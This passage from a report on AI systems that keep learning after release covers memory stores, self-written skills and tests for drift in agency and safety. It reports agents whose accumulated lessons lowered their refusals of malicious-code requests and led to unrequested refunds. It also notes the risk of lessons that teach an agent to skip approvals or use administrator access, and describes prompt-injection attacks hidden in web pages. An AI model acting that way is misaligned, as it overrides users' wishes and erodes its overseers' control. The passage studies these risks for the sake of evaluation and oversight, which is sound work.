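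For a shared model that keeps learning, the training declaration would leave out a sequence of later versions, which the developer could at least save and number. With personal adapters, it would leave out a separate history for each user, and even a new declaration for the main model would describe a system that few people were using in that form.

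## Memory, retrieval and self-written skills that leave the weights alone

A system can also learn from use without changing its weights, by writing to an external store and later reading part of it back into its context window. The system then behaves differently, but an inspector comparing its weights with the declared checkpoint would find an exact match.

Two systems from 2023 started this line of work. Reflexion had a language model reflect in words on its failures and use the reflections to plan better. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and reused them as skills. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises Reflexion and similar methods for building up context only within a single interaction, and so never accumulating knowledge. More recent methods keep what the model writes across interactions.

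### One loop through three tasks

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a simple version of the loop for agents that browse websites or repair software:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded.
3. The model writes up to three short lessons. A success yields strategies to repeat, and a failure yields mistakes to avoid.
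4. The harness saves the lessons together with the user's request.
5. When a new request arrives, the harness finds the most similar earlier request and copies its lessons into the agent's instructions.
6. The agent acts with those lessons in view, and the loop starts again.

To compare requests, the harness uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is

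cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The following example builds on two shopping tasks from the paper. The third task, the wording of the lessons and the three-number embeddings are made up.

First, a user asks when they made their first purchase on a site. The agent's memory store is empty. The agent looks only at the page of recent orders and reports a date from it, and the judge marks the answer as a failure. The agent writes a lesson: "A page of recent orders may leave out older ones. Open the full order history before answering." The harness saves the lesson with the request's embedding, (0.8, 0.6, 0).

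Next, the user asks for the cheapest of the best-rated men's shoes with at least five reviews. The memory store contains only one experience, so the harness retrieves it even though it has little to do with shoes. ReasoningBank instructs the agent to discuss whether to use each lesson, so it can ignore this one. After a lot of browsing, the agent finds the category filter and completes the purchase. It then writes a second lesson, "Filter by category before comparing products", which the harness saves with the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8).

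Finally, the user asks how much their first order cost. The embedding of this request is (0.96, 0.28, 0). Its similarity to the first request is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 ≈ 0.94, and to the shoe request it is 0.96 × 0.6 ≈ 0.58. So the harness retrieves the lesson about order histories, and the agent opens the full list straight away.

In the tests, an agent with memory found the correct date for the first purchase, which an agent without memory got wrong. The shoe purchase took 29 steps without memory and 10 with it.

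The same model acts, judges its own work, writes the lesson and later follows it, and no person takes part in this loop after making the request. In one set of shopping tasks, the judge was correct only 72.7% of the time, although simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. The agent also retrieves lessons by how similar the requests are, regardless of whether the lessons are wise. If it had once concluded that asking for approval wastes time, it would retrieve that lesson with every similar request.

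Lessons can also become more sophisticated. Ouyang and colleagues traced how one strategy for finding information about a user changed. It began as advice to look for navigation links. Later versions involved rechecking identifiers and using the available search filters, and eventually comparing the results with the task's requirements.

### Facts, documents, lessons and skills

A store's contents matter more for agency than the harness's retrieval method. The effects in this table are inferences from how each kind works, not measurements.

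| What the system stores | Example | Likely effect on what it does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a user | "Prefers morning flights" | Usually small: it asks fewer questions |
| Documents | Company manuals, past reports | Moderate: it needs less help, but the user still sets most aims |
| Lessons and strategies | "If the first supplier has no stock, try the next one" | Large: it gains new sub-goals and reasons to continue after an obstacle |
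| Executable skills and changes to the harness | A script that files a weekly report; a loop that retries failed jobs | Largest: it can complete longer tasks and may start work that nobody requested |

The boundaries between memory, retrieval and skills are loose because a text note can hold anything. It might record a fact, such as "The user is busy on Mondays", or give an instruction, such as "the user is busy, so don't ask before booking", which removes a chance for a person to intervene. Documents can also contain instructions. A system that looks things up in a library is learning after release if it adds its own reports to the library and relies on them later. Looking things up in a fixed library doesn't count, because nothing changes as a result of use.

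Executable skills let an agent complete longer tasks by reducing the number of steps it has to get right. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. It completes the whole job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If a saved script replaces 15 of the steps and works as reliably as one step, the job has only six steps and the success rate rises to about 74%, even though the model is no better at any individual step.

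Changes to the harness go further, because the harness controls how often the model runs, which tools it uses and when it stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program, tests the new versions and uses promising ones as starting points for more edits. Pacchiardi and colleagues place changes to an agent's architecture at the same level as changes to its weights, above memory and skills. This makes sense for a declaration about agency, because a rewritten harness can turn a model that answers one question at a time into one that keeps working for hours.

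Commercial assistants already use several of these mechanisms. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite ChatGPT's memory across sessions, the team memory that Anthropic added to Claude in 2025, and Claude's agent skills. Such product names don't tell an assessor much. For example, they don't show who wrote a skill. One that the system wrote after a week of use is learning after release, but if the developer wrote it, it is part of the released system and belongs in its description.

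### How much the stores improve results

ReasoningBank adds new lessons to its store and never removes any. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) maintains a single "playbook" of short entries. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries or corrections. A conventional program merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the model.

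*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Training-Free GRPO; Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, 2025) has the model attempt the same problem several times and write down why some attempts did better. It builds a library of these notes from 100 practice problems before the test, so its results show what such a library can do but do not come from learning during use.

The table compares models with and without these stores. WebArena has tasks on test websites, and AppWorld has tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial reports. AIME is a difficult American mathematics contest.

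| Method | Model | Test | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Gemma 3 12B | WebArena, shopping only | 17.1% | 24.1% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| ACE | GPT-OSS-120B | AppWorld | 34.6% | 42.2% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.5% |
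| ACE | Llama 3.3 70B | FiNER | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| Training-Free GRPO | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 29.1% | 33.5% |
| Training-Free GRPO | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | AIME 2024 | 80.0% | 82.7% |

DeepSeek made the largest gain, on AppWorld, with a playbook that already contained lessons from training tasks. When it started without that playbook and learned only from the test tasks as they arrived, it still reached 56.1%. It never saw the correct answers and relied on signals such as whether its code ran.

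The lessons have to come from experience. When the Youtu-Agent Team asked DeepSeek to write the same number of lessons without attempting any problems, its AIME score did not improve. Failures are useful too. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on WebArena's shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) automates more of the process by having the system improve both its stored context and the skill it uses to write that context. According to the paper, this makes learning 13.6 times faster than with ACE and requires 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. Even the update rule described in a declaration could therefore change after release.

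These experiments are weaker evidence about agency than about capability. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash needed an average of 8.3 steps per WebArena task, down from 9.7, and the reduction was larger on tasks it completed than on those it failed. DeepSeek also made fewer tool calls as its library of mathematical lessons grew. Both systems became more efficient, but this doesn't show that they became more persistent. The researchers measured success, steps and cost, and did not test whether the agents took actions nobody had asked for. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current ones.

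### When a store makes a system worse

More memory does not always help. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier experience, and 44.4% with lessons from four, which is only about half the gain. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that additional lessons introduce conflicts or noise. An operator could cause a change of this size by editing one number in the harness.

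A store can also lose its contents suddenly. Zhang and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites its whole memory at each step. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the system's accuracy was 66.7%. After the next rewrite, only 122 tokens remained and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no memory. ACE avoids full rewrites by changing individual entries.

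Poor feedback is harder to fix. When DeepSeek learned from FiNER tasks without access to the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. A wrong label in a financial report produces no error message, so the model had little to learn from and could store mistakes as lessons. On a second financial test, which required calculations, the same method raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately added harmful lessons. Accuracy on FiNER fell from 78.3% without interference to 66.7% when every update was harmful, but only to 76.1% when one in five was. The smaller drop is reassuring, but other kinds of bad lesson might not reduce accuracy at all. An agent that learns to skip approvals could complete more tasks, and a judge that looks only at outcomes would mark each one as a success. Stored content also affects what the system does and therefore what it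 stores later, so it can reinforce itself, as Pacchiardi and colleagues warn. They also consider it plausible that stored memories could erode a system's safeguards.

### Whether a lesson can do the work of a weight update

Training-Free GRPO copies a method that does change the weights. In ordinary GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The training system then computes

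Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where mean(r) is the average reward in the group and std(r) the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two of five attempts earn 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. The successful attempts get a value of about +1.22 and the failures −0.82. The update makes the first kind more probable and the second less.

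The training-free version replaces this number with a sentence. The model summarises the attempts, explains why some succeeded, and then adds, deletes or changes entries in its library. If all attempts earn the same reward, it writes nothing, just as Âᵢ would be zero in the original method. The weights θ stay fixed, but the model draws its answers from p(answer | question, E; θ), where E is the library, so changing E changes the probabilities.

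For a simplified model, it is possible to prove that a lesson has the same effect as some change of weights. This is the argument in *Learning without training* by Dherin and colleagues (2025). Consider one block of a transformer, the usual design of language models. Its attention layer combines information from the whole context into a list of numbers for the last token. The next layer multiplies that list by a grid of weights, W. Let a be the list without the lesson in the context and a + d the list with it. The second layer then computes W(a + d). Now change the weights to

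W′ = W + (W d) aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is the list a written as a row and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Without the lesson, the changed weights give W′a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d), which is exactly the result that the original weights gave with the lesson.

For example, let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 2), and let W have the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). With the lesson, the layer computes W(1, 2) = (7, 4). The formula gives W′ the rows (7, 3) and (4, 1), so W′(1, 0) is also (7, 4).

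The proof is correct, but it covers only one block and one position in the text, and it omits the shortcut connections found in real transformers. More importantly, W′ depends on a and d, which depend on the question, so a different question generally needs a different W′. The proof therefore does not produce one set of weights that permanently contains the lesson. Nor does it show that every weight update has an equivalent note. The distillation methods in the previous section are meant for the harder problem of finding one lasting change that imitates a lesson across many questions, and they solve it only approximately.

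The proof shows that, for any particular request, a stored lesson can have the effect of a weight update. This weakens one possible defence of a declaration, because a developer could truthfully say that no weight has changed since release even if the system now computes something different.

### Reading, editing and deleting what a system has learned

Removing the lesson makes d zero in the formula above, so the model returns to its original weights W and its original behaviour. This is the main practical advantage of a store. If DeepSeek lost its playbook, it would presumably fall back to about 42% on AppWorld, and the drop would clearly show an assessor what the system had learned. Zhang and colleagues also point out that people can read the entries and remove those that are outdated, wrong or private.

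Size makes review harder in practice. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, the longest roughly the length of a novel. A reviewer could read one of these, but not one for each of 100,000 users. ReasoningBank would require even more reading over time because it never deletes anything. An entry's text also does not always reveal its effect. "Use the quickest route" is harmless advice for a shopping site, but in an office it might lead an agent to use an administrator's account.

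Deleting a lesson can also leave its influence behind. Suppose an agent follows a lesson for a month and writes 50 more based on what happened. If the operator then deletes the first lesson, the other 50 remain, and some of them may recommend the same behaviour in different words. Erasing the whole store would remove those lessons, but also everything useful. Neither kind of deletion would undo what the agent has already done outside the store, such as scheduling a job on another computer. And if the developer has used the lessons to train the model, as Dong and colleagues did, deleting the text does not undo that training.

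### Whether the model's own ability sets a limit

A store might matter less for a declaration if it could never take a system far beyond the declared model's abilities. The mathematics results support this view. Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 percentage points on AIME 2024 from a library that cost about $4 to produce. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of the same size, started from almost the same score, 29.6%, and reached 67.0% after reinforcement learning that cost about $10,000. The gain from changing the weights was more than eight times as large, although the two models are not identical.

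The Youtu-Agent Team emphasises a different comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a far larger model, scored 82.7% with an $18 library, well above any of the trained 32-billion-weight models. It scored 80.0% without the library, so 13 points of its nearly 16-point lead over the best of those models came from the larger model and fewer than three from the lessons. The comparison supports using a stronger model, but it is rather weak evidence that a store of lessons can replace training.

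On websites, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash with ReasoningBank completed 48.8% of the WebArena tasks, more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory. DeepSeek-V3.1 with its playbook came close to the leading AppWorld agent of the time, an IBM system based on GPT-4.1 that scored 60.3%. In software repair, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory fixed 38.8% of the issues, while Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory fixed 54.0%.

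This is probably because notes supply missing information better than missing skills. A note can tell an agent where a site keeps old orders, but it can't make the agent good at algebra. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect the most benefit on tasks that need detailed knowledge of a field, complicated tools or a particular environment. They also found smaller gains with Llama 3.3 70B, which they attribute to the noisier feedback that weaker models write. However, having a stronger model extract the lessons made little difference. DeepSeek's accuracy on FiNER was 78.5% when GPT-5.1 extracted them and 78.3% when DeepSeek extracted its own.

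The limit seems real for capability, but it protects much less against a rise in agency. A model that can already repeat a failed step needs no new skill to become more persistent, only a note to keep trying. Much of an office assistant's dependence on its user also comes from lacking local information, such as which folder to use or who can approve a payment, and a memory store can hold that information.

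In June 2026, Goemans, Altman and colleagues made a broader case against relying on facts about the model alone, in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. They define non-model gains as improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training, and describe three kinds. Inference gains come from using more computation on each answer. Systems gains come from tools, prompts and scaffolds, including schemes for repeated self-improvement. Asset gains come from restricted resources, such as classified data. Memories and self-written skills fit best under systems gains. The paper discusses continual learning separately, as something that typically changes a model's parameters.

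One of their examples is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software. Developers try to anticipate such combinations when they test a model, but Goemans and colleagues argue that developers can't predict them all. A good scaffold costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy a published one. Better models also make elaborate scaffolds more effective, so the problem could grow even if the model remains the most important part of the system.

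The paper considers the objection that the underlying model still sets the limit, and concedes that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. It replies that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available systems improve, even if the most capable models still determine the upper limit of what is possible. It argues for keeping rules about models and complementing them with other measures. It does not measure how much progress comes from outside the model, and calls for research to find out.

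This argument applies to training declarations. Building a library of lessons doesn't add to the computing power used for training, and the company that operates the library may not have trained the model. Goemans and colleagues think the provider of a system should take some responsibility for its risks if the system is much more capable than the underlying model. For a system that writes its own lessons, that provider would also be the one with access to the library.

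## Testing whether a system has become more agentic since release

To measure how much a system's agency has changed, an assessor needs a saved copy of the baseline, many tasks, and measures that separate agency from skill. Most published experiments measure safety instead, so the evidence on agency is still largely indirect.

### The before-and-after test

The test has five steps:

1. At release, the developer saves everything that determines the baseline's behaviour: the weights, the harness, the starting contents of the external store and the settings for generating answers.
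2. When a test is due, the assessor copies the current system and switches off its learning, so that the test itself changes nothing.
3. Both versions attempt the same tasks with the same tools, permissions and time limits, in a simulated environment where mistakes do no harm.
4. The current system attempts the tasks again with its store emptied.
5. The assessor compares the results.

The fourth step helps to locate the source of a change. Let A(W, M) be the measured agency of a system with weights W and store M, and let 0 mark the baseline and t the current version. The drift then splits into two parts:

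A(Wₜ, Mₜ) − A(W₀, M₀) = [A(Wₜ, Mₜ) − A(Wₜ, M₀)] + [A(Wₜ, M₀) − A(W₀, M₀)]

The left-hand bracket is the store's contribution and the right-hand bracket is the weights' contribution. Suppose an office assistant kept trying after a refusal in 10% of runs at release and now does so in 30%, or in 14% with its store emptied. The store accounts for 16 of the 20 percentage points of increase and the weights for the other four. If the system can also rewrite its harness, the assessor needs another run with the original harness restored.

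If a system whose weights and harness have not changed still differs from the baseline after its store is emptied, it may have saved something elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw kept what it learned in notes, logs, skill files, changes to Python code and the file that holds its core instructions, so deleting only the notes would have left much of its learning in place.

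In a safety test in *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often once the researchers had removed the agent's accumulated memory. A long prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains, so a careful test also includes a run with neutral text of the same length in place of the stored lessons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks without lessons, 51% with them, and 38% with neutral text of equal length, so the lessons' content caused nearly all of the increase.

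### Measures for each part of agency

| Part of agency | Test situation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task | Jobs that take a skilled person from five minutes to several days, with no help available | The length at which the system completes half the jobs |
| Choice of sub-goals | Jobs that the system can finish with the access it has | Share of runs in which it asks for wider access or tries to obtain it |
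| Persistence | A tool fails, an administrator refuses access, or the user says stop | Share of runs in which it continues, and the number of further attempts |
| Unrequested action | Ordinary jobs with opportunities to do more, and periods with no job at all | Actions with outside effects that nobody asked for, per 100 runs |

Requests for wider access are only a partial measure of sub-goals, but they are easy to count and matter for control. An assessor should record suggestions separately from actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, describes agents that may propose actions but carry them out only after the user approves. A system that moves from suggesting actions to taking them has become more agentic, even if the actions are the same.

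The idle periods matter because some systems start work when nobody is using them. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent whose harness detects idle time and launches exploration tasks to build its skills. A test made up only of user requests would miss this activity. GenericAgent does this by design, so the behaviour belongs in the baseline, and only an increase would count as drift.

Length of task is the hardest of these measures to interpret. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures autonomy as a function of task complexity, which allows comparisons between different kinds of work, but a system may reach a higher level just by becoming more skilled. In *Synergy* (2026), for example, an agent's success rate on a set of software repairs rose from 63.0% to 82.6% with one model as it accumulated experience, but it proposed a repair about 95% of the time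 throughout. This is evidence of greater skill but not of greater initiative.

### How many tasks the test needs

Language models give different answers on different runs, so small tests produce differences by chance. For a measure that records success or failure, the number of tasks needed per version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates to tell apart. The value z₁ = 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level). The value z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). To distinguish 40% success from 50%, the calculation is 2.8² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.1² ≈ 384.2, so each version needs about 385 tasks.

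The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the assessor can compare them task by task and may need fewer tasks. For example, about 155 are enough if only the new version completes 15% of the tasks and only the old version completes 5%. Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes many more runs. For an increase in unrequested actions from 1% of runs to 2%, it takes about 2,300 runs per version.

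A loop like Cursor's, with a new checkpoint every five hours, would produce 144 checkpoints in 30 days. Testing each on 385 tasks would take more than 55,000 runs. If a task took an hour on average, 77 copies of the system would have to run in parallel to finish before the next checkpoint arrived. If each checkpoint's test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the assessor would also expect about seven a month from a system that had not changed.

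It is better to test less often and always compare with the original baseline than to compare each checkpoint only with its predecessor. If every update raised the success rate by half a percentage point, detecting a single increase from 40% to 40.5% would take about 151,000 tasks per version. After 20 updates, or roughly four days, the rate would have risen by ten points, and 385 tasks per version would probably be enough to detect that.

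### The misevolution study

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest before-and-after experiments so far, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean that a system's own learning takes it in an unintended and harmful direction without an attacker. They tested four pathways: changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the part of the harness that arranges the model's steps).

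Tests of the model pathway used systems that train on tasks they generate themselves. In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems and learns to solve them. After this training, a coding model with 7 billion weights refused 0.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 31.3%. Another system, SEAgent, operates a desktop computer and practises on tasks of increasing difficulty. After training, it carried out a request it had previously refused, to put a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers. Its overall rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, although it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving tests meant to keep bots out.

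For the memory pathway, they used SE-Agent, a separate coding agent with a similar name, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, it neither refused nor fully succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

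A drop from 159 refusals to 87 is too large to be chance, but the researchers changed two things at once. The "before" prompt only told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, while the "after" prompt contained the memories and also encouraged the model to use them. The study's baselines also show how much the setup matters. Qwen2.5-72B took the same malicious-code test in both the memory and the workflow experiments, and before any learning it refused 46.3% of requests in one and 36.3% in the other.

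Another memory experiment comes closer to measuring agency. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a record of past actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy only 2%. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, the model refunded the customer's latest order. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without memory, but with it the number of cases with unsafe responses ranged from 14 of 40 (GPT-5) to 39 of 40 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). These counts come from one run.

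The refund fully counts as an unrequested action, since it spent money and nobody had asked for it. However, the researchers wrote the records by hand, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the case strongly encouraged this behaviour. The total also combines unrequested actions with the opposite error, failure to act. In another case, a model told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply when it should have sent them to hospital.

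To see whether such a habit could develop without hand-written records, the researchers ran a simulated service desk for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between the last stable test and the next one, it had granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This is better evidence that experience itself can produce unrequested action, but it comes from one model and ten test questions.

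To test the tool pathway, researchers had agents write a small program for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases, either because the program had a flaw or because they used it carelessly. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the time. These tests show poor security judgment, but they don't measure whether learning made it worse.

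For the workflow pathway, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent. The final version generated three answers and chose among them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after this seemingly harmless change. The choosing step favoured detailed answers, and for a malicious request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

Shao and colleagues compare ability before and after for four systems, and all four also became better at their work. SE-Agent, for example, solved 60% of a set of software problems with its memory and 46% without it. A developer who tracked only performance would have seen an improvement.

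### How well the fixes worked

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each pathway. The table shows one example of each. Higher figures are safer.

| Pathway | Fix | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
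| Tool | Instruction to check each project for safety | Refusals of malicious projects | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Safety instruction at the choosing step | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every fix helped, but none restored the original behaviour in the cases where an original figure was available. The memory instruction lowered the average rate of unsafe responses in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, while removing the memory lowered it to zero. The instruction did not reduce the agent's success on software problems, so there is little reason to leave it out. The researchers also proposed scanning new tools for flaws and having a second model check each reuse, but did not test either idea.

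Almost all these experiments measure safety, not agency. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small.

### Repeat tests in 2026

Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the original study's, repeated the memory and tool tests in February 2026 on 11 newer models. Ten became less safe with memory on the 40 cases. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 40% to 100% in sales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields. Unlike the models in the original study, the other ten gave unsafe responses to at least 40% of the sales cases even without memory, so memory does not explain all of their final rates in sales.

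The prompt-based fix was unreliable. It removed GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but had no effect on those in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales. In tests with hidden malicious code, a safety reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate from 95% to 2.7% but left Seed-OSS at about 89%. Each field had only ten cases and the test of reused tools only 25, so most of the differences between models are not informative, though the large shifts are.

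Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring agency. They gave seven models lessons from harmless tasks only, left the weights fixed, and tested them on harmful tasks in web browsers and simulated homes. The models carried out more of the harmful tasks in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the misleading ratings in Liu and colleagues' test, went from carrying out 17% of the harmful browser tasks to 23%. The effect was stronger when the models retrieved more lessons, and it persisted in runs of more than 800 steps.

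The proposed explanation is that records of completed tasks contain many examples of how to proceed and few of when to stop, so learning from them strengthens the tendency to act relative to the tendency to refuse. A stronger tendency to act is part of agency, although in this experiment it appeared in response to users' instructions.

Part of the increase also came from skill. In the simulated homes, between 18% and 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of the model's commands. Commands that had previously failed for technical reasons now worked. Adding lessons from refused requests largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

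Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave four models the instructions that one agent had rewritten and tried 30 attacks with commands hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against every model, and successes against Qwen3-32B fell from 16 to 10. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. Whether learning makes agents more or less safe seems to depend on what they learn from.

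No published study appears to have directly measured growth in autonomy by comparing task length, persistence, requests for access and unrequested action before and after a period of use. Companies may have unpublished measurements of this kind. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026) stresses that an evaluation cannot establish that a change is safe unless it observes the relevant safety attributes, the authority to activate the change, or the response to it. The same applies to agency, since a success rate does not show whether an agent asked permission during the task.

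### Evaluating trajectories

Even a perfect before-and-after test would measure only the change that has already occurred in one copy. A system that learns separately for each user may develop in thousands of different ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating its trajectory, or how its behaviour changes with experience. They want evaluators to identify the kinds of behaviour the system could develop and how probable each is, and to forecast how a particular copy will change.

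The mapping would take place in a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system learn in parallel over many sessions. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its next task. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning, test each copy and then let it resume learning. For an office assistant, they could run 500 copies through a simulated year, half with impatient users, and measure persistence after every simulated month.

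These runs would also provide training data for a forecasting monitor. Each example would pair a system's state and its next experiences with the behaviour later measured in the sandbox. After release, the monitor would estimate, for example, the probability that an assistant will exceed a set limit on unrequested actions within 50 sessions. It would also warn when its forecasts were becoming unreliable. Bigelow and colleagues have built a simple version for learning within one conversation, but the larger scheme is still an untested proposal.

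#### Sensitivity to small differences

Forecasting works best when similar experiences lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially:

δₙ ≈ δ₀ · e^(λn)

Here δ₀ is the initial difference between two copies, δₙ is the difference after n sessions, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which sets the rate of growth. If the difference doubles every ten sessions, λ is about 0.07, and an initial difference of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after about 66 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 sessions. Weather forecasts have the same limitation, even though meteorologists know the governing equations well.

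Nobody has shown that ordinary AI memory is chaotic in this sense. In the simulated service desk, one refund seems to have changed the agent's later behaviour. This suggests that small events can have large effects, but a single sudden change does not show that small differences grow exponentially.

#### Several possible end states

A system may also settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. If every copy in the sandbox starts near one pattern, the evaluators may never see the others. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a possible example. After its first bold experiment failed, a research agent became cautious, and the caution reinforced itself. The researchers concluded that the agent would not have left this pattern without outside prompting. An agent whose early risks paid off might instead settle into a habit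 of taking them.

Sandbox runs can reveal a bad end state, but they cannot prove that there are none. If 300 independent runs all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In a service with 100,000 personal memory stores, that rate would affect about 1,000 users. The estimate also assumes that real users behave like the simulated ones, and an attacker would deliberately behave differently.

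Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems so that these problems arise less often. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two slightly different copies closer together after the same experience. Other options are to limit how much experience a system can accumulate before someone checks it, and to pause or reverse learning automatically when forecasts become unreliable. These restrictions might remove some of the personalisation that makes learning useful.

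#### Objections and replies

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply to five alternative views:

- Perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They answer that this is an empirical question, and that evaluating trajectories would provide the missing evidence.
- Users can already build new agents around a model that its developer never tested. They agree, and see trajectory evaluation as part of the solution, since such agents often learn too.
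- Existing monitors, such as output filters, might be enough. They consider filters useful for clearly harmful outputs but likely to miss new abilities and tendencies, or to detect them too late.
- Developers already use fine-tuning and adversarial tests to explore what a model might do. They accept that the aim is similar, but point out that these tests ignore information about how a particular copy is being used.
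- Researchers in traditional online learning already have evaluation methods. Those methods allow a full test after every update because the tasks are few and well defined, which is impossible for a general assistant that learns separately for each user.

The replies about filters and traditional methods are persuasive, because a filter examines one output at a time and full retesting is too expensive. The reply to the objection about chaos is weaker. It justifies the research, but a regulator who has to decide about a product now cannot rely on forecasts that may be impossible. For now, a direct comparison with the baseline is better evidence, even though it detects a change only after it has happened.

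### Whether agency has been shown to grow

The evidence does not show whether online reinforcement learning makes systems more or less agentic. The main public account is Cursor's own report on Composer, which became less agentic when it asked too many clarifying questions. Shao and colleagues compared two ways of training a coding model on problems it had generated itself. Safe responses fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with reinforcement learning, and to 52.3% when the model imitated its own correct solutions. Reinforcement learning reduced safety less, but this is weak evidence about learning from live users, which the study did not test and where rewards depend on what users happen to like.

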